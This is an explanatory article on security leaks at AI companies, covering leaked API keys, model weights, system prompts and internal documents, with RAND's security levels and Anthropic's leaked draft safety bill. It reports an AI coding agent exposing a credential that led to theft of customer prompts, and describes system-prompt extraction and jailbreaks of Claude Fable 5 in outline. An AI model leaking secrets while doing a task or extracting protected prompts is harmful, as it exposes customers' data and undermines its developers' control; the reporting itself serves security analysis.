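Caturegli said that the second leak pointed to "deeper negligence and a broken security culture" at xAI. Two leaks in five months look bad, but many of xAI's competitors had leaked keys too. Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI businesses, except the few with no presence on GitHub. It found verified leaks of keys or other credentials at 65% of the companies it examined, which would be about 30 companies. Two Wiz researchers published the report in November 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds*.

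Wiz searched further than an ordinary scan would, covering the full history of repositories, deleted forks, gists (short snippets that people share on GitHub) and the logs of automated jobs. It also identified employees and outside contributors and searched their personal repositories. It looked for key formats from AI services that standard scanners often miss. One company had leaked a credential despite having no public repositories of its own and only 14 members on GitHub.

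Almost half of Wiz's warnings either did not reach the affected company or got no reply. Many companies had no official channel for such reports. Others, including the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, fixed the problem promptly.

Wiz sells security products, so it benefits if AI companies worry about leaks. The headline figure also counts a company that leaked one minor key in an employee's old project the same as a company that exposed its models. Wiz describes a few serious cases but does not say what share of the leaks were serious. The survey is good evidence that leaks are common at AI companies, but weaker evidence of how much harm they could do.

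Established software companies have the same problem. GitHub found more than 20,000 credentials in its own repositories when it first scanned them, and took nine months to deal with them all. Another security vendor, Truffle Security, searched 224 million public repositories for *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) and found 543,699 credentials that still worked. Half of them had been public for more than 784 days. xAI's 60 days is short by comparison, but the count excludes keys that their owners had already revoked, so it overstates how long exposed keys usually keep working.

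### Scanning, short-lived keys and outside reports

The fastest protection is a scanner that reports a leaked key to the company that issued it instead of to the person who leaked it. In June 2021, GitHub began checking every public upload for OpenAI keys and forwarding any it found to OpenAI, which disables them automatically (GitHub, 2021). The whole process takes a few seconds. With the same arrangement, xAI's first leaked key would have stopped working on the day it appeared, whether or not the employee read his email.

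xAI was years behind. GitHub added xAI keys to the formats its scanner recognises in *Secret Protection expands default pattern support (May 2025)* (2025), after the first leak. In August it announced, in *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025), that push protection also covered them. Push protection blocks an upload that contains a recognised key unless the developer overrides the warning. By May 2026, xAI had joined the programme that OpenAI uses, and it now disables leaked keys and emails their owners.

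Scanners can only find keys whose format they know. Truffle Security estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which recognised credentials reach public code, but 51.8% of the working credentials it found were of types that push protection does not recognise. Keys from newer AI companies are especially likely to go unrecognised. GitHub began blocking keys from Mistral, a French AI developer, by default only in August 2026 (*Secret scanning coverage updates*, GitHub, 2026). Wiz advises AI companies to ask scanning services to add their key formats, and to scan for their own keys in the meantime.

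Another approach is to make keys expire. Howland, in *Another Day, Another Leaked API Key*, argues from the Elez leak that long-lasting keys are outdated. She was writing for SPIRL, a security vendor, but xAI's first leak supports her argument. That key was public for 60 days, and would have been useless for 59 of them if it had expired after a day. Even a day may be too long if a thief is watching for new keys. In the LiteLLM attack, somebody was trying stolen credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious version's release. Keys that last an hour are safer, but programs then need a reliable way to fetch new ones, and a failure in that system can stop all of them at once.

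xAI could also have limited what each key opened. GitGuardian's *X AI API Key* notes that the owner of an xAI key can restrict it to chosen models. Few employees can have needed all 60 models for one project, and a narrower key would have exposed fewer of them. The same page notes that xAI does not let owners restrict a key to approved network addresses, which would have made a stolen copy useless from anywhere else.

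Some leaks will get past all of this, and the company will then depend on a stranger to report them. A security.txt file costs almost nothing and is useful if it leads to an address that somebody reads, and if that person can have a key revoked at any hour. Reports can still arrive by unexpected routes. *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own* (Kenst, 2026) describes an email about a key to Mailinator, an email-testing service that Kenst does some work for. An OpenAI model had found the key in a public repository and used it, and OpenAI copied Kenst in because it thought he might know whom to contact. He passed the report on. The email identified the affected account without repeating the key, so people could forward it safely.

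### What a thief keeps

Revoking a key does not recover anything taken while it worked. For xAI's keys, that would be the models' answers. Other keys give access to far more. At one company that Wiz did not name, a deleted fork contained a token for about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Repositories there usually hold a model's weights, so a thief might have been able to download whole models and keep running them after the company revoked the token.

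Together AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, leaked customer data this way in 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent put a credential in one of the company's public repositories. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts that customers had sent in June and July, and an intruder downloaded them before the company undid the change. The prompts included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. If a customer had pasted a real key into a prompt, Together AI could not have revoked it on the customer's behalf, and neither of them could have made the rest of the text private again.

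## Model weights and system prompts

xAI could make its leaked keys useless because every request that used them went through xAI's own servers. Leaked weights and leaked system prompts stay useful without the developer's servers, so the developer has nothing to switch off. Weights are much easier to protect beforehand. A developer can keep them in a few guarded data centres, because customers need only the model's answers. It cannot lock up a system prompt in the same way, because the model reads the prompt in every conversation and users can get models to reveal what they have read.

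### LLaMA, March 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported that a torrent of the system appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, one week after Meta began taking requests. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, so no single host can remove it. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, somebody proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the torrent link to the project.

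Meta kept its release strategy after the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still had no easy access to the model while malicious people could get it if they looked. His criticism was reasonable, since the approval process now mainly held back people who followed the rules. But Meta would have gained little by withdrawing LLaMA from approved researchers, because people with leaked copies would have kept them.

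The harm from the leak is hard to measure. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that each widely available model gave people another chance to discover a dangerous capability. Meta let anyone download later Llama models, so nobody can now separate the leak's effects from those of Meta's own releases.

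Case-by-case approval was a weak control because Meta checked each researcher once and then handed over a complete copy. If 1,000 people receive a model and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). With 30 recipients, it would be about 3%.

### Mistral, January 2024

The next well-known leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan, and users speculated that it came from Mistral. Some thought the company had leaked it on purpose, since it was known for releasing models with little announcement. As VentureBeat reported, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model.

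Mensch added that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the file smaller and the model cheaper to run but usually lowers the quality somewhat. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a copy. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it did not stop anyone from using the model.

Mensch's statement settled the rumours and gave the public a reason to think the damage was small. But the model was better than the word "old" suggests. The Decoder reported that in most early user tests it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Mistral had built it on Llama 2, one of the models Meta gave away after the LLaMA leak.

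It is less clear whether Mistral decided against a takedown. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the leaked model's Hugging Face page, one user wrote that Mistral "seems to not care", but this is an outsider's impression and does not show what the company asked for in private. A takedown would have achieved little by then, because people had already downloaded the model and started testing it.

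RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights cites both incidents, and counts one of them, arguably both, as a known case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Stronger defences against hackers would not have prevented the Mistral leak, because the company had given a customer access to the model. They probably would not have prevented the LLaMA leak either.

Neither model would be worth stealing today, because anyone can download much better ones. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, and no confirmed theft or leak at a leading developer seems to have become public since. However, the token that Wiz found made one company's private models accessible to strangers.

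### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. The report describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
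| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Two-person approval; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
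| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for copies serving customers; eight independent layers |

RAND warns that a company cannot make up for a security gap in one area by spending more in another. If a developer guards its main data centre well but a researcher keeps a spare copy of the weights on a laptop, a thief will target the laptop. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says researchers at AI developers still sometimes keep weights on their own machines, but expects this to become less common.

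The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. The earlier calculation supports such a limit if every authorised person can take a copy. The number of authorised people matters much less if most of them can only use the weights through software that blocks copying, which is partly why RAND recommends such software.

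Nearly all the experts supported confidential computing, in which specialised chips prevent someone who controls the rest of the machine from reading the weights, even while the model is running. In mid-2024, RAND judged the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

RAND also concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The main obstacle is commercial, because a company can disconnect a stored model from every outside network but has to connect a working copy for customers to use it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements for data centres, and it argues that these need to leave researchers productive. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5. It warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, in which case a company that stays at one level may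 become less secure.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval, which RAND calls multiparty authorisation, requires a second authorised person to agree before an engineer does anything sensitive with the weights. A thief then cannot get the weights with just one employee's password, and a dishonest employee has to recruit or deceive a colleague.

Deceiving a colleague may not be difficult, because someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day from people they know will probably stop reading them closely. The control works best when requests are rare, which is another reason to let staff run and test a model without being able to copy it. If there are only two requests to copy the weights in a typical week, the second person can ask what each copy is for and where it will go.

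Internal approval rules can't protect a copy that a company has already given to someone else. Requiring a second signature at Mistral might have led someone to ask whether the customer needed the weights, but once the customer had them, one of its employees could leak them without Mistral's approval.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It helps protect model weights because they are so large. RAND put them in the terabytes for leading models in 2024. At a limit of 10 million bits per second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take a little over nine days to leave the network. That gives the security team time to notice the transfer and cut the connection while the thief has only part of the file.

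The limit has to apply to all the network's exits together, or a thief can split the file between them. Somebody also has to monitor the traffic, because a limit only delays a theft that nobody notices. A thief who can process the weights inside the network can shorten the transfer by quantising them first. If the terabyte holds 16-bit weights, cutting them to four bits reduces the time from nine days to just over two.

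RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view makes sense for a different kind of traffic. Ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 200,000 English words per second, so one cluster of machines could answer many customers within the limit. But an engineer who needs to send a new model to another data centre cannot wait the nine days it would take at that speed. At 1 gigabit per second the transfer would take about two hours and 13 minutes, but a thief could copy the model just as quickly. A company could keep the low limit for ordinary traffic and require two-person approval for each large transfer.

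Egress limits do not protect research methods. A one-page description of a new training method might contain 3,000 characters, or about 24,000 bits. It would leave the same network in less than three milliseconds and look like any other short message. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a glimpse of a screen can reveal some methods, and employees carry others in their heads when they leave.

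The 2026 report adapts the five levels to research methods and identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. A company can collect its weights in one place and protect them there, but RAND explains that its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people, many of whom need the methods to do their jobs. Limiting who knows a method therefore hinders research as well as leaks, and disrupts a company's work much more than limiting who can copy a file.

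### What developers have promised

Several developers have promised to strengthen their security as their models become more dangerous. RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, which link a model's capabilities to the protections it must have. The commitments are voluntary, and RAND argues that they work only if outsiders understand how secure a company's measures actually make it.

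Developers do not publicly state which security levels they have reached, so the speaker in the FAR.AI talk could offer only a personal estimate. Withholding some details is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker. But an independent assessor could confirm that a company meets a level without publishing how. Until developers allow this, their promises to protect weights are evidence only of what they intend to do.

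### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can learn from a model even if its weights are perfectly guarded, because the company sells the model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

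Distillation does not give the firms the original weights. They still need a model of their own and the computing power to train it, and the result may be worse than the original. But egress limits cannot prevent distillation. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 GB of text, which would take 80 minutes to send at 10 megabits per second, and the company would be sending it to paying customers. RAND's SL3 includes a more suitable measure, a cap on the number of requests made with the same credentials, though a firm can get round this by opening many accounts.

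### Claude Fable 5's system prompt, June 2026

A system prompt is more exposed than a model's abilities because it is ordinary text, and one successful extraction can reveal all of it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, by alphasignalai, reports that within about a day someone known as Pliny the Liberator had posted what he called the full system prompt on X and GitHub. It was about 120,000 characters long. TechRound presented the incident as a warning about employee leaks but gave no evidence that an employee was involved. Pliny is known for getting models to break their rules and would not have needed an insider's help.

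Anthropic had not confirmed that the text was genuine when VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported on it. The article warned that such texts can be incomplete, altered or mixed with material from other products. TechRound gives the prompt's length as 1,585 lines, while Sankrityayan (2026), in *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, describes a "near-complete" copy of 3,826 lines. The two could be different captures or the same text with different line breaks.

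Part of the leaked text was already public. Anthropic publishes the core of the prompt for its Claude apps, and the version dated 9 June runs to about 22,000 characters, less than a fifth as long as the leaked text. One of the revelations in a popular X post quoted by TechRound is that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version for approved organisations, but the published prompt contains the same statement.

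The remaining 98,000 or so characters are probably mostly instructions for particular tools and features. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a similar gap in the prompt for the next version, Fable 5.1. The published text no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end a conversation, but the model could describe detailed rules for using it. When he asked where these rules came from, the model answered that Anthropic adds further instructions depending on which features are switched on. Models can be wrong about themselves, but this explanation is consistent with the difference in length.

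### Stars and forks from before the leak

According to the same post on X, the repository had 26,400 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 4,700 forks. TechRound cited these figures to show how far the leaked prompt had spread, but nearly all of the stars and forks were older than the leak. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 System Prompt Leaked* identifies the repository as CL4R1T4S, a collection of prompts from many companies' products. Pliny created it in March 2025, and by late April Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, had counted 1,346 stars.

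beam's *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S*, a profile on another tracking site, shows about 26,000 stars and 4,700 forks at a time when nobody had updated the repository for a month. That must have been before Pliny added the Fable 5 prompt, because the number of stars rose well above 26,000 within days of the leak. Changelog Nightly's *CL4R1T4S, container and more!* (2026) gives 33,521 for 13 June, and Changelog Nightly's *ponytail, improve, CL4R1T4S, iptv and more!* (2026) gives 37,434 for the day after.

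The leak therefore attracted roughly 11,000 new stars to the repository by 14 June. But the 4,700 forks are almost no evidence of interest in the leak, since people made them before the repository contained the prompt. To learn how far a leak has spread, a company should compare such figures with those from before the leak.

### Treating the prompt as public

Some companies have stopped trying to keep their prompts secret. One is Vercel, a US software company whose tool v0 builds applications from a conversation with the user. In *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0*, Willison quotes its chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, who wrote after a leak that the company had at first been "paranoid about protecting the prompt" and had added complicated processing to hide it. Vercel gave this up before the leak. Ubl argued that the prompt is of little use without Vercel's models, tests and interface,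 and compared it to "a broken ASML machine without a manual" (ASML makes the equipment that produces advanced computer chips). His argument is somewhat more credible because Vercel had already stopped protecting the prompt, since a company that has just lost a prompt has an obvious reason to call it worthless.

Anthropic takes a similar position. In a 2026 post about Fable 5's safeguards, it wrote that techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks" and that it does not intend to prevent them. According to the same post, it does try to prevent jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards) that help people carry out cyberattacks. Separate AI systems check for dangerous requests, so someone who has read the prompt still has to get past them.

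The events of June 2026 support this distinction. TechRound reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 worldwide. The leaked prompt does not seem to have had a comparable consequence.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes leaked system prompts in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, OWASP advises companies not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. Anyone who extracts a prompt containing a database password has the password, even if the prompt tells the model never to reveal it. But if the prompt only says that administrators may delete accounts,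 and a separate program checks whether each user is an administrator, a stranger who reads the prompt still cannot delete anything.

A leaked prompt can still help an attacker. Penligent, which sells security-testing software, points out that the prompt may list the tools a model can use and when it uses them. An attacker who learns that an AI assistant can send email can look for ways to misuse that ability. The attacker could also discover the feature by using the product, which is a good reason to restrict what the assistant can do with email.

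Publishing the prompt, unlike keeping quiet about a leak, lets users see which rules the model is meant to follow and gives them an official text for checking at least part of any leaked copy. They can also track changes between versions. Willison compared the published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section of instructions against reproducing song lyrics. He connected it with a lawsuit that music publishers had brought against Anthropic a few days earlier. Publishing prompts allows outsiders to draw inferences like this one, which the company may not welcome.

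Anthropic, however, publishes only part of its prompts, and none for Claude Code or Cowork, its tool for office work. Unpublished prompts have leaked anyway. Pliny posted a text of more than 270,000 characters within hours of Fable 5.1's release on 1 September 2026. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks* describes another repository, with about 70,000 stars, that includes prompts from Claude Code and from OpenAI, Google and xAI products. Rivals can therefore read most of what Anthropic withholds, although customers still have no official version.

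Before launching a product, a company can review its system prompt assuming it will become public. The company should remove any credentials, customer details and unannounced plans, and enforce any rule that protects data or money in software rather than through the prompt.

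## First public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can revoke a leaked key or rewrite a leaked prompt, but when internal messages or draft documents leak, it mainly controls its own account of what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic handled that account differently in three cases between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI told its staff about an intrusion but kept it from the public. Anthropic twice confirmed a leak on the day journalists reported it, and the second time it had to correct part of its statement within days.

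### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees exchanged messages, and obtained details of the company's technologies. OpenAI told its staff in April of that year, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The breach became public about 15 months later, on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that the hacker did not appear to have ties to a foreign government, which seems to have been the company's reason for not telling the authorities.

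There is a reasonable case for telling only the staff. Employees could change their passwords and stop posting sensitive material on the forum, whereas outsiders probably had no need to act. Neither Morris nor GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* mentions the intruder taking customer data. Announcing the breach would also have revealed to other attackers that OpenAI's researchers discussed their work on a forum that somebody had already broken into.

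None of this explains why OpenAI did not tell the FBI, because a company can report a crime without publicising it. Investigators might have known of other intrusions by the same person, and they could have tested OpenAI's belief that he was a private individual. That belief mattered a great deal to the decision, and a victim can easily get this wrong because an intelligence service has good reason to make its work look like a lone hacker's. Even if OpenAI was right, a private individual can sell what he has taken. The company could work out which systems he had entered and perhaps which messages he had opened, but not who else later read them.

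Critics inside the company worried less about this hacker than about who might follow him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. According to GZERO Media, employees worried that if a private individual could break in, so could a foreign adversary such as China. On this view, OpenAI's reassuring belief that the hacker was a private individual made its defences look worse, because states have far more people and money than he had.

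The breach was weak evidence about how well OpenAI protected its model weights, because someone who can read a forum cannot necessarily reach them. But staff explain research methods to one another in messages, so it was good evidence about how well OpenAI protected those methods.

The US government also had an interest in knowing about the breach. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to slow the country's AI development, and GZERO Media points out that it would have to rethink this approach if China could steal what it needed from poorly protected companies. Officials were making that policy in 2023 without knowing that somebody had broken into a leading developer's internal discussions.

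OpenAI made no public statement in 2023, so its first statement was the one it made to its staff. Nothing in the later reports suggests that it misled them. But telling them meant that a large group of people knew about the incident, including some who would later leave the company or come to disagree with it. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 and said that the memo was not the reason.

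The delay meant that OpenAI could not choose when the story broke. Two days before the Times report, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito had pointed out that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored users' conversations as plain text, which any hacker who got into the computer could read. OpenAI quickly fixed the app by encrypting the conversations. The two problems were unrelated, but Morris covered them together as signs of a company with security trouble. In April 2023 the news would have been only that a hacker had broken into a forum, but by July 2024 it was also that OpenAI had kept quiet about the break-in and had since dismissed an employee who complained about security.

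It is harder to show that OpenAI lost any business because of its silence. Morris notes that the company was still growing more dominant when the story appeared and was signing more and more deals with media companies.

### Anthropic's unpublished drafts, March 2026

Anthropic could not have kept its first leak of 2026 quiet, because it learned of the leak from journalists. On Thursday 26 March, Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could access a large store of unpublished files behind the company's website. Anthropic closed the store to outsiders, and Fortune published its story at 10:25 p.m. US Eastern time that day.

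It helped Anthropic that Fortune waited to publish until the files were out of reach, because readers could not download them. Fortune's warning also seems to have reached the right people much faster than the one to xAI, where GitGuardian spent several hours just finding an address. Companies without a working address for security reports still tend to answer reporters.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains how the files became publicly accessible. Anthropic kept its blog posts, images and documents in the central store of its content management system, the software it used to publish web pages. The store did not require a login, and it made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the store could therefore find drafts that appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website.

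Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the material at Fortune's request and said it contained close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos. Others described an unreleased model, which Anthropic called the most capable it had trained, and an invitation-only retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend the retreat. The title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

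The same day, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the cause was "human error in the CMS configuration" (content management system) and that the problem had nothing to do with Claude or any of the company's other AI tools. Reporters had reason to ask about AI tools because Anthropic had boasted of using Claude to automate much of its software development, and several other technology companies had recently had trouble with AI-written code. The spokesperson described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication" that did not involve customer data, core infrastructure, AI systems or security architecture.

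Anthropic also confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers, as the drafts had revealed. It called the model a "step change" in capabilities, with particular advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. It said the retreat was one of a series of events it had held over the past year.

Most of this statement held up. Cybersecurity professionals who examined the data for Fortune also concluded that the store made files public by default and that Anthropic had apparently forgotten to restrict some of them. The description of the contents was less accurate. An image about someone's parental leave is unlikely to have been a draft for publication, and Nolan thought it was for internal use.

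Anthropic's mistake was small and understandable. It replied within the day, but one person spending 30 seconds on each of 3,000 files would need 25 hours to review them. Anthropic could quickly establish how the store was set up and that customer data was kept elsewhere, but it probably could not know what was in every file. If the spokesperson had described "most" of the files as early drafts, the statement would have been true and nearly as reassuring.

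None of the statements Nolan quotes addresses whether anyone besides Fortune and its experts had copied the files. The store's access logs, if Anthropic kept them, might have shown whether anyone had. The question matters more now because AI coding tools can search such stores automatically and spot patterns in file names that a person would miss. Nolan names Anthropic's own Claude Code as an example. Closing the store ended the exposure, but Anthropic had no good reason to assume Fortune was the first to find it.

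The risk was well known. In 2018, Apple revealed the names of new iPhones in a file on its website a few hours before announcing them. In late 2025, it launched a redesigned App Store site with debugging files left active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. The App Store mistake closely resembles the one Anthropic made with Claude Code five days after the Fortune story. Anthropic again blamed human error.

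Both explanations appear to be true, but the second made the first less reassuring, because a system that publishes a file whenever someone forgets a step will eventually publish another.

Confirming the new model did Anthropic little harm. Fortune had already seen the documents, so a denial would have been false and a refusal to comment would not have kept the information secret. The news was also flattering, since it presented Anthropic's next model as its best. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how open Anthropic would be about something embarrassing.

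### The draft AI safety bill, October 2026

On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, citing three people with knowledge of the effort. Anthropic confirmed the draft the same day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill represented proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, a policy document from earlier that year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, in which the spokesperson added, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

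Anthropic went well beyond confirming that the draft was real. It also claimed that the draft matched its published framework, and it apparently endorsed the contents. Anyone could check whether the draft matched, because the framework had been public since June.

In the framework, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block or deter the release of models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of total computation), and only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic also asked Congress in June not to block state AI rules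 unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

The draft bill was narrower in several places. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws on public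 disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

Some narrowing is normal when a general principle becomes a statute, but a risk can be significant without being imminent. The framework's wording could plausibly cover a model that might help someone build a weapon in two years, while the draft's probably would not. The draft's provision overriding state laws, known as preemption, was harder to reconcile with the framework. Anthropic had said it would accept preemption in return for a rigorous federal law, so the two documents matched only if the rest of the draft was rigorous.

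Many AI safety advocates thought it was not. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected self-certified evaluators to compete for business by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

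The critics also objected to the court's role. It would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Because the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, he thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they already were.

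Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards of its own, so only another act of Congress could make the rules stronger. This limit is an odd choice for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help by the following year. But Hashim credits the draft with handling company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

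Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved. In June the government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and such an order would naturally make a company worry about officials who can act alone. Hashim thinks this fear explains the draft but doesn't excuse it. The government might abuse the power to act alone, but it might also need that power against a reckless developer, and the critics thought Anthropic had worried too much about abuse.

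### The correction

By Monday 19 October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, had answered the critics in a post on X. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post at length and disputes it point by point.

Cimino said federal policymakers had asked what the framework might look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of offices. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language. His firmest promise was that Anthropic would rewrite the part on preemption, which Hashim quotes him as calling "not precise enough". The new wording would "better match the intentions" of the framework and make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and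 regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

He conceded less on other points. He defended the courts' role in guarding against abuse, but accepted that the bar could not be so high that the government never used its power. He noted that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law, but said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

Mowshowitz thought the promise about preemption was better than standing by the original wording but still unacceptable, because the draft did not offer the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had set as its condition for overriding state laws. He also thought Cimino had failed to acknowledge the bill's central fault. In his view, the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. He pointed out that the government had already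 done this with Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies, and said he would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. Cimino had likened the draft's emergency power to the way the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces, but Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without notifying the company.

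He was also not much reassured to hear that the text was only a draft for discussion. A company that circulates a bill tells lawmakers what it would accept, and they may start bargaining from there.

Anthropic's first statement was therefore right that the draft was genuine but wrong that it matched the framework. When Cimino promised to make the preemption wording match, he conceded that it didn't yet. Anthropic had written both documents and could have compared them before it replied to Politico. The statement's endorsement of "these" sensible policies is more open to interpretation, because it might have referred to the framework's policies rather than every clause of the draft. Few people who read the statement next to the leaked text would have taken it that way.

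More details came out on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said he had not read the text. He said his staff had gone further than intended by turning a set of concepts into a complete document, and had made the preemption wording too broad. He also described the document as less than a formal bill, although the spokesperson had called it "this bill" in October. He agreed with Cimino that congressional offices had asked for the text, and said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

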